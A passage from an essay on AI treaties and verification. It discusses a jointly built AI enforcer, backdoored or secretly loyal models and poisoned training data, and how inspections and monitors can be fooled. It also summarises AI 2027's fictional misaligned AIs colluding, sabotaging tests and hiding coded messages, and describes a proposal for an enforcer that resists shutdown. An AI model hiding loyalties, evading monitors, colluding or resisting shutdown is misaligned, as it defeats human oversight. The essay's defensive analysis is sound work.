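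A rival's options start with espionage and escalate to covert sabotage, in which insiders corrupt training data or hackers degrade a training run. The next steps are open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks and his co-authors think that the builder cannot defend against all of these. Burying a data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and would still leave the data centre exposed to hackers and disloyal staff.

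They therefore want governments to preserve this vulnerability and make it less dangerous. States would agree on what each step of the ladder means, place large data centres far from cities, and use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. They also suggest AI inspectors that report only whether a facility is building a forbidden model, much like the inspector Shulman imagined. On this view, a state that tried to build an enforcer alone would invite sabotage and would need its rivals' consent to finish.

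This kind of vulnerability would give rivals the chance to act on a failed inspection, which made waiting worthwhile in the example. It works only if rivals can see the project in time and stop it reliably, and both are doubtful. Critics of MAIM include Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, which points out that MAIM, unlike nuclear deterrence, does not centre on retaliatory strikes. A state that starts a nuclear war may lose its cities, whereas a state whose AI project fails may lose only the project and can try again. If success would bring dominance over every rival, even a modest chance of it may be worth that risk.

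Sabotage can also fail. Mueller observes that the size and diversity of the American AI industry already make it hard to attack effectively. Attacks small enough to conceal may do too little damage, while those large enough to stop a project are likely to reveal who was responsible and invite retaliation. Hendrycks and his co-authors consider the unpredictability of training runs an advantage because it gives saboteurs cover. But it could also lead a builder to mistake an ordinary failure for sabotage and retaliate against an innocent state.

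Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) returned to the proposal after months of debate in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They expect powerful states to threaten sabotage in any case and see the task as turning that impulse into something stable. This expectation is a good reason to agree on rules for sabotage, but a weaker reason to rely on it to stop a determined builder. Uncertainty about whether sabotage would work may also tempt a frightened rival to skip the lower steps of the escalation ladder.

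### Whether racing defeats its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. They argue that these assumptions, which people usually use to justify a race, make racing extremely dangerous.

They argue that a state could race without a serious risk of war only under one of three conditions. Its rivals might not understand what is at stake, but then there would be no race to win. It might keep the project secret, which is unlikely given the chips, energy and staff involved. Or its rivals might expect to win themselves, but this requires a contest so close that nobody has time to spare for safety. Better security could stop rivals from keeping up by stealing the research, but it would also give them more reason to attack.

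A machine that could defeat any army would also threaten its builder if it escaped control, and a lead that grew quickly enough to be decisive would leave little time to develop safeguards. Even if the machine stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign states. Katzke and Futerman therefore argue that a democracy that won the race to build such a machine might not remain democratic.

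They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table, read in the usual order, swaps the 2 and the 0, which does not fit the argument.) If q is the chance that the other state holds back, a state can expect 10q from restraint and 2q + (1 − q) from racing. Restraint is better when q is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent.

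The conclusion depends on how much a lone winner gains. If winning alone were worth 12 instead of 2, racing would be the better choice whatever the other state did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. Governments that expect to control both the machine and the consequences may well value winning alone that highly. The argument is most likely to persuade a government that takes war and loss of control seriously.

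### The case for a leading democracy

Some writers think a democracy should go first despite these risks. Katzke and Futerman cite two 2024 essays that favour a lead for democracies, one by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and one by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. That same year, a congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. On this view, somebody will build the most powerful systems, so it should be a government that answers to voters and courts. A comfortable lead might also give that government time to make the system safe.

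In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue against waiting for an agreement. They believe American courts would enforce a treaty against American companies while the Chinese leadership ignored it. As precedents, they cite Germany's violation of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's poor record on arms control. They therefore want the United States to deny its adversaries access to the technology and move as fast as possible, to keep what they call "escalation dominance".

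Dodge and Hochberg's history also supports the case for an enforcer. They say the other parties to the Treaty of Versailles knew about Germany's violations but lacked the will to respond. A machine that imposed consequences automatically might fix that problem, though Germany would hardly have accepted one that belonged to France.

The best reply to the democratic case is that a government's accountability to its own citizens gives foreigners little protection. Foreigners have no vote, and an election could turn an impartial enforcer into a partisan one. A race would also weaken that accountability, because the winning system would probably be built hastily and in secret, as Katzke and Futerman expect. A builder that announced escalation dominance as its goal would confirm its rivals' suspicions and, in the earlier example, make them more likely to attack.

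The case for going first is much stronger when a rival will build anyway. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the United States considers both outcomes equally disastrous, it builds. An agreement that cut the chance of China building to 5 per cent would reverse the decision.

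Researchers disagree about whether an agreement could do that. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to stand out from civilian AI, which would make it possible to verify restraint. Vaynman and Volpe think that civilian and military AI are nearly indistinguishable, and that inspections thorough enough to tell them apart would expose too many secrets. If they are right, the fallback of building first becomes harder to reject, but it also becomes harder to convince a rival that the enforcer is impartial. A leading democracy could try to reassure its rivals by admitting inspectors while they could still stop the project, or by sharing the construction work. Either step would reduce the lead on which the case for going first depends.

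## Building the enforcer jointly

A leading state could build the enforcer alone and let its rivals inspect the finished model before it receives any authority. The state would give up far less this way than by building the enforcer jointly. If inspection could rule out a hidden loyalty, states would have little reason to accept the expense and delay of joint construction.

### Why inspecting the finished model is not enough

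One way to hide a loyalty is to plant a backdoor. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until it receives an input with a secret feature, called the trigger. Suppose an enforcer reads power meters to decide whether a data centre has carried out a forbidden training run. A state that knew the trigger could insert it by altering the last digits of its meter readings, too slightly to attract attention, and the enforcer would class the run as lawful.

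Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that even thorough inspectors can miss such a backdoor. Their strongest result is that, for certain simple networks with one hidden layer, inspectors who have the network's parameters and all its training data have no efficient way to tell a backdoored network from a clean one, unless they can solve problems that cryptographers believe to be intractable. A broader result applies to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories), but only when inspectors can only submit inputs and read outputs. These inspectors have no practical way to find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original.

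These proofs do not cover a large language model whose parameters the inspectors can read. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the stronger kind of result to some deep networks, but only those with a random first layer that training leaves unchanged. With language models, the more immediate difficulty is that inspectors don't know what trigger to look for. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), a private condition activates a model's hidden loyalty. If the condition is that two particular countries are close to war, the loyalty may never appear in a test.

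Inspectors' prospects have also improved since 2022. The most common way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data with examples that pair the trigger with the response the attacker wants. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) showed that inspectors with full access can reconstruct the rule behind such a backdoor from no more labelled examples than the attacker used. If training can teach a model the rule, inspectors can learn it by running the same training on their own examples, so the attacker cannot teach a rule that is too hard for inspectors to learn.

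Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one experiment, the trigger depended on a single secret position in a list of 16 numbers. The attacker's models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the inspectors' reconstructions with 85 to 93 per cent. When the trigger depended on all 16 numbers through a secret key, both sides did no better than guessing.

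But inspectors need labelled examples of the trigger. Kaneko found that an existing search method could extract enough of them from the backdoored model when the trigger combined up to eight strings of text, but most attempts failed with ten. The search also targeted the attacker's chosen response, and inspectors of an enforcer would not know what disloyal act to search for. The result does not apply to backdoors that someone writes directly into the parameters or plants through the random numbers used in training, as in the undetectable cases.

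A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds numbers but gets a random 15 per cent of sums wrong. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results. The random number cancels out, and every question the program receives looks random, so an error planted at x + y rarely affects the result. All three answers are right about 61 per cent of the time. If the user repeats the procedure 101 times, the majority result is right about 99 per cent of the time. The defence works only when the true answers follow a suitably simple pattern. They do when an enforcer adds up power readings, but nobody has found such a pattern for judging whether three linked training runs count as one.

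Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest verifying the training itself, if everyone has agreed on the procedure and the trainer only supplies computing power. Joint construction applies this idea to the whole process, from writing down the enforcer's duties to setting the rules for switching it off.

### Agreeing on duties, data and code

The first step is to write a document setting out what the enforcer should do. In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Neyman compares it to a model spec, in which an AI company describes how its model should behave. States could write detailed rules, which are easier to check but leave gaps. Or they could write general principles and appoint a panel of people or AI systems to interpret them, which fills the gaps but gives the panel a lot of power. Neyman also considers telling the enforcer to resolve ambiguities the way a fair bargain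 between the powers would, with each power's influence in proportion to its strength. That might give states a reason to keep building up their strength.

A party can cheat at this stage by accepting a vague phrase that it expects to exploit later. For example, if the treaty exempts "civilian" training runs, a state could move its military research to a civilian ministry. The parties could guard against this by attaching several hundred invented cases with agreed verdicts to the treaty. Any case they cannot agree on reveals an ambiguity while they can still fix it. They might have to leave some disputes out of the treaty. Neyman accepts that China might not sign without an exception for Taiwan, though this would exclude one of the disputes most likely to start a war.

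The parties then have to agree on the training data, and they can't read all of it. If it runs to ten trillion words, a thousand people reading 250 words a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need about 330 years. Each side could use its own software to screen what the other contributes. They could also limit themselves to text published before the negotiations began, which leaves less opportunity to write poisoned examples for this enforcer. A smaller, better-checked collection would be safer but would probably produce a less capable system.

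Poisoned examples that survive the screening are especially dangerous. Later checks will not catch them, because the agreement requires training on the data once both sides have approved it.

The code is much shorter than the data, so experts can read it. But a party could hide a flaw in one of the many standard programs the code relies on, such as the compiler, which translates the code into instructions for the chips. Each party could compile the same code with its own tools and compare the results. The parties would need to investigate any unexplained differences before training starts.

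### Training the model and checking the record

To train the enforcer, the parties could build a data centre on neutral ground, inspect the chips before installing them and guard the site together. A party could cheat by supplying chips with a flaw added during manufacture that might alter a calculation or leak the model. Tamper-resistant chips might eventually reduce this risk. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, however, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect most verification methods of this kind to need years of research and development, and they call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order".

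Alternatively, each side could run the whole training process on its own chips and compare results along the way. This would expose any change that only one side made. But it doubles the cost, and different chips round numbers slightly differently, so the results may diverge even if both sides are honest. It also leaves each side with a complete copy of a powerful model.

Verifiers can check a training run with less compute by re-running only part of it. Shavit proposed this kind of check in 2023, and Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud developed it the same year. Scher and Thiergart include it in a system where data centres keep a register of what their chips have done and verifiers repeat some of the declared work.

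The team running the computers divides the training into segments and saves a copy of the model's parameters at the end of each. It also records the data, code and random numbers used in each segment. Once this record is fixed, the verifiers choose segments at random. They load the parameters saved at the start of a segment, repeat the declared work, and compare the result with the parameters saved at the end. If someone secretly changed the data or edited the parameters, the two will not match. The verifiers have to allow for rounding differences, and a cheater may try to hide small changes within that allowance.

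How well this works depends on how many segments the cheater has to alter. If f is the fraction of altered segments in a long run and the verifiers check n of them, the chance of catching at least one is about:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of segments are altered, 300 checks have a 95 per cent chance of catching the tampering. In a run of 10,000 segments, that chance falls to about 26 per cent if the cheater alters only ten segments, and to 3 per cent if the cheater alters only one. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding that one segment, the verifiers would have to re-run 9,500 segments, which is almost the entire training run.

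One segment could hold a lot of poisoned data. If ten trillion words are split evenly among 10,000 segments, each contains a billion words. The 10,000 trigger examples in Kaneko's experiment contained 16 numbers each, so they would fill far less than a thousandth of one segment. But lists of numbers like these made up a tenth of Kaneko's training data, and the same examples might have little effect in a much larger run. Later training might also erase their influence. Verifiers could therefore use part of their budget to check the last segments, which have the least training after them, and any segment that changed the parameters unusually.

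A dishonest party could plant a backdoor through its choice of the random numbers used in training. Re-running the training with the same numbers would then reproduce the backdoor and match the record. Goldwasser and colleagues list three remedies: the verifier can supply the numbers, the trainer can prove that it drew them properly, or several servers can draw them together, provided that at least one is honest.

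The third remedy suits rival states best, because neither has to trust the other's numbers. Each side picks a number at random and deposits a sealed record of it, so that it can't change the number later. Both then reveal their numbers and combine them so that the result is random as long as at least one side chose honestly. A side that dislikes the result could still refuse to reveal its number and demand another draw, so the rules would have to penalise refusal.

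Even a perfect record of the joint training doesn't cover work done elsewhere, so a party might secretly train an altered version and substitute it later. Scher and Thiergart's register helps because a state can use it to argue that its known chips had too few unexplained hours for a forbidden training run. They also expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective. These seem well suited to catching a planted loyalty, since several people would probably have to know about it and any one of them could reveal it.

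### Keeping, changing and retiring the model

When training ends, the parties have to decide who holds the model's parameters. A state with a private copy could search it for weaknesses, or remove the treaty's restrictions and use the model for its own purposes. A state with sole control of the original could replace it with a different version.

The parties could keep the only copy of the system at a site that both guard. They could also encrypt it and divide the key, so that neither can decrypt it alone. To guard against substitution, both would record a digital fingerprint of the parameters, a short code that changes if any parameter changes, and check it whenever the system starts. Scher and Thiergart describe a related safeguard, in which a protected area of a chip runs only code that both sides have approved and keeps sensitive data hidden from each. They warn that existing chips may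 not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

If the enforcer needs both halves of a divided key to keep running, a state that it has just caught cheating could stop it by withholding its half. If the enforcer instead runs without fresh consent and both states must agree to stop it, a state that benefits from a malfunction can refuse. One compromise is to let either state pause the enforcer for, say, three days at a time, at most twice a year, and to require wider agreement for a permanent shutdown. A cheating state could still plan its violations for the six days a year when it can pause enforcement.

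The duties will also need to change. Suppose better algorithms double what developers can achieve with a given amount of computing every year. If the treaty's cap on computing stays the same, after three years a lawful training run will achieve what once took eight times as much computing. The parties would have to lower the cap, but states that benefit from the existing cap could refuse.

Neyman would let the major powers amend or retire the enforcer only by consensus, and would have the enforcer resist any other attempt to shut it down or change its aims. He would avoid naming the United States and China in the rules, because they may not still be major powers in a century. Someone would then have to decide which countries count as major powers, and a party could try to gain control by manipulating that decision. A consensus rule also gives every major power a veto, so the first version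 of the enforcer may be very hard to replace.

Neyman's proposal would let the enforcer improve itself or build more powerful successors, so that it can safely permit other countries to have more capable AI. This creates a further problem, because the joint work on data, training and custody applies only to the original system. If the enforcer designs its own successor, states must either repeat that work on a system they understand less well or trust the original to pass on its aims. Requiring both sides to check how a successor was built before it takes over would slow the enforcer's improvement, perhaps so much that it falls behind the AI it is meant to contain.

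### One enforcer or several

States that cannot complete these steps together might build separate systems. Neyman suggests that a Chinese system could oversee the United States and its allies while an American one oversees everyone else. Each state would know its own system well but be overseen by its rival's. He leaves open what happens if the American system tries to stop an invasion of Taiwan and the Chinese system tries to stop the American one.

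The two systems could instead judge every case together. Suppose an honest system detects 90 per cent of breaches and reports a breach in 5 per cent of cases where none occurred, and that the systems err independently. The table shows the chance that a state faces enforcement under three voting rules. The last column includes a third, neutral system.

| Situation | Both must agree | Either can act | Two of three must agree |
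|---|---|---|---|
| Breach, all systems honest | 81% | 99% | 97% |
| No breach, all systems honest | 0.25% | 10% | 0.7% |
| Breach, accused state's own system always protects it | 0% | 90% | 81% |
| No breach, rival's system always accuses | 5% | 100% | 10% |

A state whose system is secretly loyal to it can break the treaty with impunity if both systems must agree to enforce it, and can punish an innocent rival at will if either system can act alone. The third system does much better in both cases, but only because it is neutral. If neither side trusts the other to build that system, the two sides again have to build a machine together.

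Deadlock does less harm when the systems only report what they find. If the American and Chinese systems disagree about a data centre, people can visit it to check, but if the systems were armed, they might fight each other.

Neyman also suggests dividing the work by function. One system would decide what action to take, another would check that the action falls within the enforcer's duties, and a third would carry it out. States could divide detection, judgement and action in the same way. A corrupt detector could then accuse an innocent state but not punish it, and the judge could not selectively collect the evidence it rules on. But any of the three systems could block enforcement, so a state could escape punishment by disabling or corrupting just one. Even without sabotage, if each system did its part correctly 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all three would do so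 in only about 86 per cent of cases.

The three systems are also unequal, because only the one that acts can use force. If it stops obeying the judge, the other two can do little more than warn people. States would therefore need more assurance about this system than about the others. They might make it as simple as possible, perhaps able only to cut power to listed sites after a valid order, but then it could not deal with a hidden data centre.

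A single shared system avoids deadlock between machines, and states need to go through the joint construction steps only once. But any flaw they miss can affect detection, judgement and action together. Using several systems protects against this only if they do not share the flaw and do not collude. Even systems from different countries might collude if they had more in common with each other than with the governments they serve.

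### Consensus-1 and collusion between designers

*AI 2027*, a fictional forecast with two endings, describes this kind of collusion. In both endings, the United States and China agree to replace their AI systems with Consensus-1, which their superintelligent AI systems design jointly on their behalf, but the terms differ between the endings.

In the "race" ending, development continues at full speed, and the American and Chinese AI systems are both misaligned. In 2029 the two systems propose replacing themselves with Consensus-1, which they say will want the United States, China and everyone else to flourish. International monitors watch the replacement. The deal is actually a compromise the two systems made to avoid fighting each other, and Consensus-1 inherits the distorted values of both. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

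In the "slowdown" ending, the American developers pause, retrain their AI and produce Safer-4, which is loyal to its American overseers. The Chinese system, DeepCent-2, is misaligned. In July 2028 it secretly offers to betray China for a share of the resources in space. The two systems then write a decoy peace treaty for the public and design Consensus-1 to enforce their real bargain while appearing to enforce the treaty. Later orders or attempts at retraining cannot override this duty. Safer-4 tells the White House everything, while DeepCent-2 tells its own government only the decoy story. Around 2030, AI systems sabotage the Chinese government's efforts to suppress protests, and the government falls in a bloodless coup. From the Chinese government's point of view, the jointly built enforcer had a hidden loyalty from the start.

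Chip monitoring works in both endings. Each country can confirm that the other has installed Consensus-1, but in the race ending neither government knows what its designers built it to do, and in the slowdown ending the Chinese government does not know. Earlier in the slowdown ending, American diplomats offer to prove that DeepCent-2 is misaligned if China gives them access to the model's parameters. China suspects a trick and refuses, but agrees to run tests designed by Safer-4, using older Chinese models to build and administer them. DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans suspect that DeepCent-2 sabotaged the tests, since it had effectively been in charge of security at the data centres.

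The story illustrates a weakness in relying on AI to design the enforcer, though it cannot show how likely such a betrayal is. Re-running Consensus-1's training would have confirmed that the designers followed their plan, but would not have revealed the plan's purpose. The people on both sides would have needed to write the duties themselves and understand how the training was supposed to instil them. They would also have needed a way to retire Consensus-1 without its cooperation.

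Keeping the two countries' AI systems apart would also help, but it might not be enough. *AI 2027* suggests that DeepCent-2 could have made its first offer through coded phrases in published writing, which Safer-4 would understand but human readers would not.

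## Starting with narrow verification tasks

A government that cannot tell whose interests an AI serves, like the Chinese government in *AI 2027*, would risk much less by using it only to sort and check evidence. The table lists four such jobs, from least to most consequential.

| Job | Input | Output | Human check | Cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting satellite and sensor data | Images, heat readings, electricity demand | A ranked list of places to look at | Analysts study the top of the list and a random sample of the rest | Wasted time, or a hidden site that nobody looks at |
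| Checking declared chip inventories | Manufacturers' sales records, states' declarations, video from data centres | A list of mismatches | Inspectors count the chips | A needless dispute, or enough missing chips for a forbidden training run |
| Examining secret code or logs | Material that the owner will show to no outsider | Yes or no to an agreed question | Trials on material with known answers, and review by a small cleared team if the owner objects | A false accusation that the owner can rebut only by revealing secrets |
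| Monitoring data centres continuously | Electric current, network traffic, chip activity | An alarm with a time and place | A site visit, or a repeat of the declared work | A stream of false alarms, or a missed run where other states have stopped looking |

Sorting satellite images suits an unproven AI because an analyst can check its judgement against the same image. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of eight proposed AI agreements, lists visual and infrared satellite surveillance among their measures. The main risk is that the AI ranks an important image last and nobody looks at it. Analysts can measure how often this happens by sampling the lowest-ranked images and slipping in pictures of known data centres. Even so, satellites would probably contribute little. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret buildings, partly because developers are getting better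 at spreading one training run across many sites.

Chips are easier to track because so few companies make them. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that Nvidia designs about 90 per cent of the world's AI chips and that TSMC manufactures about 90 per cent of those (interview in *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*, Center for Humane Technology, August 2026). An AI could compare the two companies' records with what states declare. Inspectors could then count the chips at doubtful sites, which Scher and Thiergart think they could start doing immediately if states let them in. Inspectors could also work by video. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this method as relatively established and intrusive only during setup. It suggests using export controls to try out such methods before a treaty depends on them.

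But small mismatches matter. If a state has five million chips and the count is off by 1 per cent, 50,000 chips could be missing. If each ran at 40 per cent of 10¹⁵ operations per second, as in the invented treaty example, together they would reach the cap of 2 × 10²⁶ operations in about 116 days. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security says in the same interview that a lot of computing power is probably untracked already, so even the first inventory would have a gap of unknown size.

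### The confidential inspector

The clearest evidence of some breaches is in code and logs that a state will not show to a rival. The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with a similar problem under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty by using an X-ray scanner. According to Fist, it scanned rail cars leaving a Soviet missile factory in enough detail to measure a missile's diameter, but not enough to reveal the rest of the design. No such simple measurement works for training logs, because someone has to interpret them.

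Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, propose giving that job to an AI model. In one of their examples, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores private data insecurely, and the company wants to keep its code secret. The model reads the code and can answer only yes or no. A treaty inspection on the same lines might go as follows:

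1. Both states approve the model, the format of the logs, the permitted answers and the exact question, such as "Did any single training run exceed 2 × 10²⁶ operations?"
2. They try the model on logs with known answers and search it for backdoors.
3. They load it onto sealed hardware. The hardware signs a digital fingerprint of the model and its software, together with a random number that the inspecting state has just chosen, so that nobody can reuse an old signature. Both states check that the fingerprint matches the model they approved.
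4. The inspected state sends its logs in encrypted form, and only the sealed hardware can decrypt them.
5. The model reads the logs and answers. A separate program blocks everything except "yes" or "no", and both states receive the answer.
6. The hardware erases its memory, so that nothing from this inspection can leak through a later one.

Limiting the answer to one word is important because models are bad at keeping secrets when they write freely. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), models wrote stories under instructions not to reveal a particular word. When Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the story, a guesser choosing between the secret word and one other was right 78 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. When the model was told to actively hide the word, the guesser was right only 25 per cent of the time, but a reader who knew this could reverse the guesser's choices and be right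 75 per cent of the time.

Even yes-or-no answers reveal a lot if a state can keep asking questions. It can ask whether a run exceeded half the cap and then, depending on the answer, whether it exceeded a quarter or three quarters. Continuing this way, it can work out the size of the run to within 1 per cent of the cap in seven questions. The parties therefore have to limit the number of questions as well as agree on their wording.

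Duddu and He (2026) say in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* that they are the first to build a system of this kind. They ran open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on a sealed Nvidia H100 chip. Even on sealed hardware, hostile questions could draw secrets out through the answers, so Duddu and He trained the models to resist such questions and had another model screen every answer. They also padded the answers to a fixed length, because an outsider could otherwise learn something from how long the model took.

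They report negligible leakage. But their design assumes that everyone trusts the chip makers, and China is unlikely to trust Nvidia and Intel that much. The design also does not cover side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from physical signs such as a chip's power use. Both China and the United States could probably carry out such attacks.

The inspector must also be accurate. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model since overtaken by newer ones, to check solutions to a thousand small puzzles, each of which required colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points shared a colour. It approved only 14 per cent of the correct solutions. An inspector with the same error rate would wrongly accuse 86 of every 100 states that had kept the rules. The model succeeded more often at writing a program to do the checking. States could have the model write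 such a program before it receives any secrets, read the code themselves, and then run it on the sealed hardware. They would then need the model's own judgement only for questions that no program can settle.

The inspected state might try to influence that judgement by hiding an instruction in the logs that tells the model to answer "no". *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) demonstrates a related attack, in which an instruction hidden in a web page made an AI agent send out a secret its user had asked it to keep. The paper proposes recording every outgoing message before it is sent, so that the secret's owner can later see what got out. This would reassure the inspected state, but it would not protect the inspecting state from a manipulated verdict. The inspector also cannot tell from the logs alone whether they are genuine.

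### Monitoring data centres continuously

To test whether an operator's logs are genuine, inspectors need a record that the operator did not write. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting a device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. Each device would compute digital fingerprints of all the data passing through it and send only the fingerprints to the inspecting state. If that state later challenged a record, the operator would have to send the original data to a secure facility, where any altered data would not match its fingerprint. If the operator had misreported one record in every thousand, 3,200 random challenges would have a 96 per cent chance of exposing at least one false record.

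The operator could watch the same stream of fingerprints through a split optical fibre and confirm that nothing else was leaking out. But a state could train a forbidden model inside the building and carry it out on a disk without sending it through the cables, so the design also needs guards at the doors.

The electric current a chip draws provides evidence of what the chip is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current while the chip did permitted work. A detector built from those recordings flagged anything that differed from them, so it needed no examples of cheating. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

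The detector's weak point is the recording of permitted work, which a dishonest operator can corrupt. When Kimpson added about 90 seconds of training to the half hour of recordings that set the alarm threshold, the detector missed all training hidden in one way and raised no extra alarms that might have warned an inspector. It still flagged undisguised training, so an inspector who tested it only with undisguised training would have thought it was working. The experiment used a small model on a single chip, and Kimpson did not test an operator who adapts to the detector.

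### Chips that check their own use

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building the monitoring into the hardware, in a design called flexHEG. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the "guarantee processor", which all the AI chip's data and instructions would pass through. The guarantee processor would sign claims about what the AI chip had done. Guarantee processors across a data centre could combine their records into one signed statement, for example that training a model took fewer operations than the cap allows, without revealing the exact number. If someone broke into the enclosure, it would erase the signing key and could also blow microscopic fuses, making the AI chip useless.

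The same device could enforce rules if it ran different software. It could stop a training run at the cap or stop working without a valid licence. The chip's owner, a group of states or someone in between could have the power to set these rules. A treaty that began with verification could therefore move to enforcement through a software update, without new equipment.

Petrie and colleagues also suggest designing chips to stop working unless they receive an update about every three months. Whoever approved the updates could then shut down a country's chips by withholding one. Requiring every state's approval would not solve this, because any one state could block the update. States that want only verification would have to let the chips keep running on the old software.

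Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of flexHEG is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and support only simpler rules. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. In June 2026 Cankaya and colleagues still listed tamper-proof enclosures as a proposed solution.

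### Six layers of verification and what exists in late 2026

Verification does not have to rely on a single method. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle confirm compliance on its own. The layers cover activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, so they could miss smaller projects.

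| Layer | Evidence | State of development in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of what a chip ran | On sale in basic form, but not designed to withstand great powers |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Designs |
| Analogue sensors | Power or current use | Laboratory tests |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Contradictions in what staff say | Could start soon |
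| National intelligence | Informants, hacking, intercepted messages | Already in use, but hard for third parties to check |

The verification layers have to show whether declared work followed the rules and whether any undeclared work took place, in known data centres or hidden ones. A state that wanted to cheat would look for whichever of these its rivals were least able to check. Whistleblower programmes and interviews both fail if staff are loyal to the project or afraid to talk. Baker and colleagues expect that states will be able to circumvent the chip features, taps and sensors until substantial further research is done.

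Confidential computing, the technology behind the sealed hardware, is the most advanced of the technical methods. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, reports that the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected one another's code and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation without revealing the data. Harack thinks this approach is ready for wide use with commercial models but says it might be "foolhardy" to assume the United States or China could not break it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that the technology suits checks on a single chip better than full frontier training runs. In late 2026, then, states could use a confidential inspector to answer a small question about commercial secrets, but they would be unwise to trust it with military secrets.

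### What a flag should trigger

Suppose an AI checks 1,000 sites, one of which is breaking the treaty. It flags a violator 99 per cent of the time and an innocent site 1 per cent of the time. On average it will raise 0.99 true alarms and 999 × 0.01 = 9.99 false ones, or about ten false alarms for each true one. The chance that a flagged site is guilty is:

0.99 / (0.99 + 9.99) ≈ 0.09

The flag is still useful, because it raises the estimated chance that a site is violating the treaty from 0.1 per cent to 9 per cent and leaves inspectors 11 sites to check instead of 1,000. If ten of the 1,000 sites were in violation, half the flags would be correct. A larger share of flags will therefore be false when a treaty deters cheating well.

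A second alarm from an independent check with the same error rates would raise the chance of guilt to 91 per cent, but rechecking the same power readings would probably repeat any mistake. Inspectors would do better to follow a power alarm with different evidence, such as network records or interviews.

Continuous monitoring makes the problem much worse. At Kimpson's rate of one false alarm in 8.8 hours, a data centre with a probe on each of 100,000 chips would have about 270,000 false alarms a day. One alarm is too few to establish the rate, but even a rate forty times lower would mean nearly 7,000 a day. Since a large training run needs thousands of chips, inspectors could wait to respond until many chips raise alarms at once. If false alarms lasted ten seconds each and occurred independently, about 30 chips would be in false alarm at any moment, and a hidden run on 1,000 chips would stand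 out. But Kimpson's one false alarm came while the chip was idle, and a whole data centre can fall idle at once, so many chips might raise false alarms together.

On these numbers, a flag justifies a closer look but not a penalty. It should require the operator to preserve its records, prompt a check based on different evidence, and give the state a short deadline to explain. If doubts remain, inspectors should visit, and people should decide whether there has been a breach. A flag alone should never trigger a power cutoff, sanctions or a public accusation.

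There is usually time for these steps, because a week of checking is a small part of a 90-day training run. A flag near the end of a run would need a faster response. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) warns that detection is of little use once someone has finished and copied the model. Daley therefore wants a quick procedure for challenging suspicious activity, followed by graduated consequences, such as closer inspection or the suspension of market access.

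States could also abuse the alarms. A cheating state might set off false alarms at many lawful sites to exhaust the inspectors, while a state that controlled the detector could make it more sensitive to visit its rival's secret facilities. The parties would therefore have to agree on the alarm threshold and limit the number of visits. They should also inspect some sites chosen at random, which would show how often the AI misses a breach and make a visit seem less like an accusation.

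### Whether inspectors need an AI

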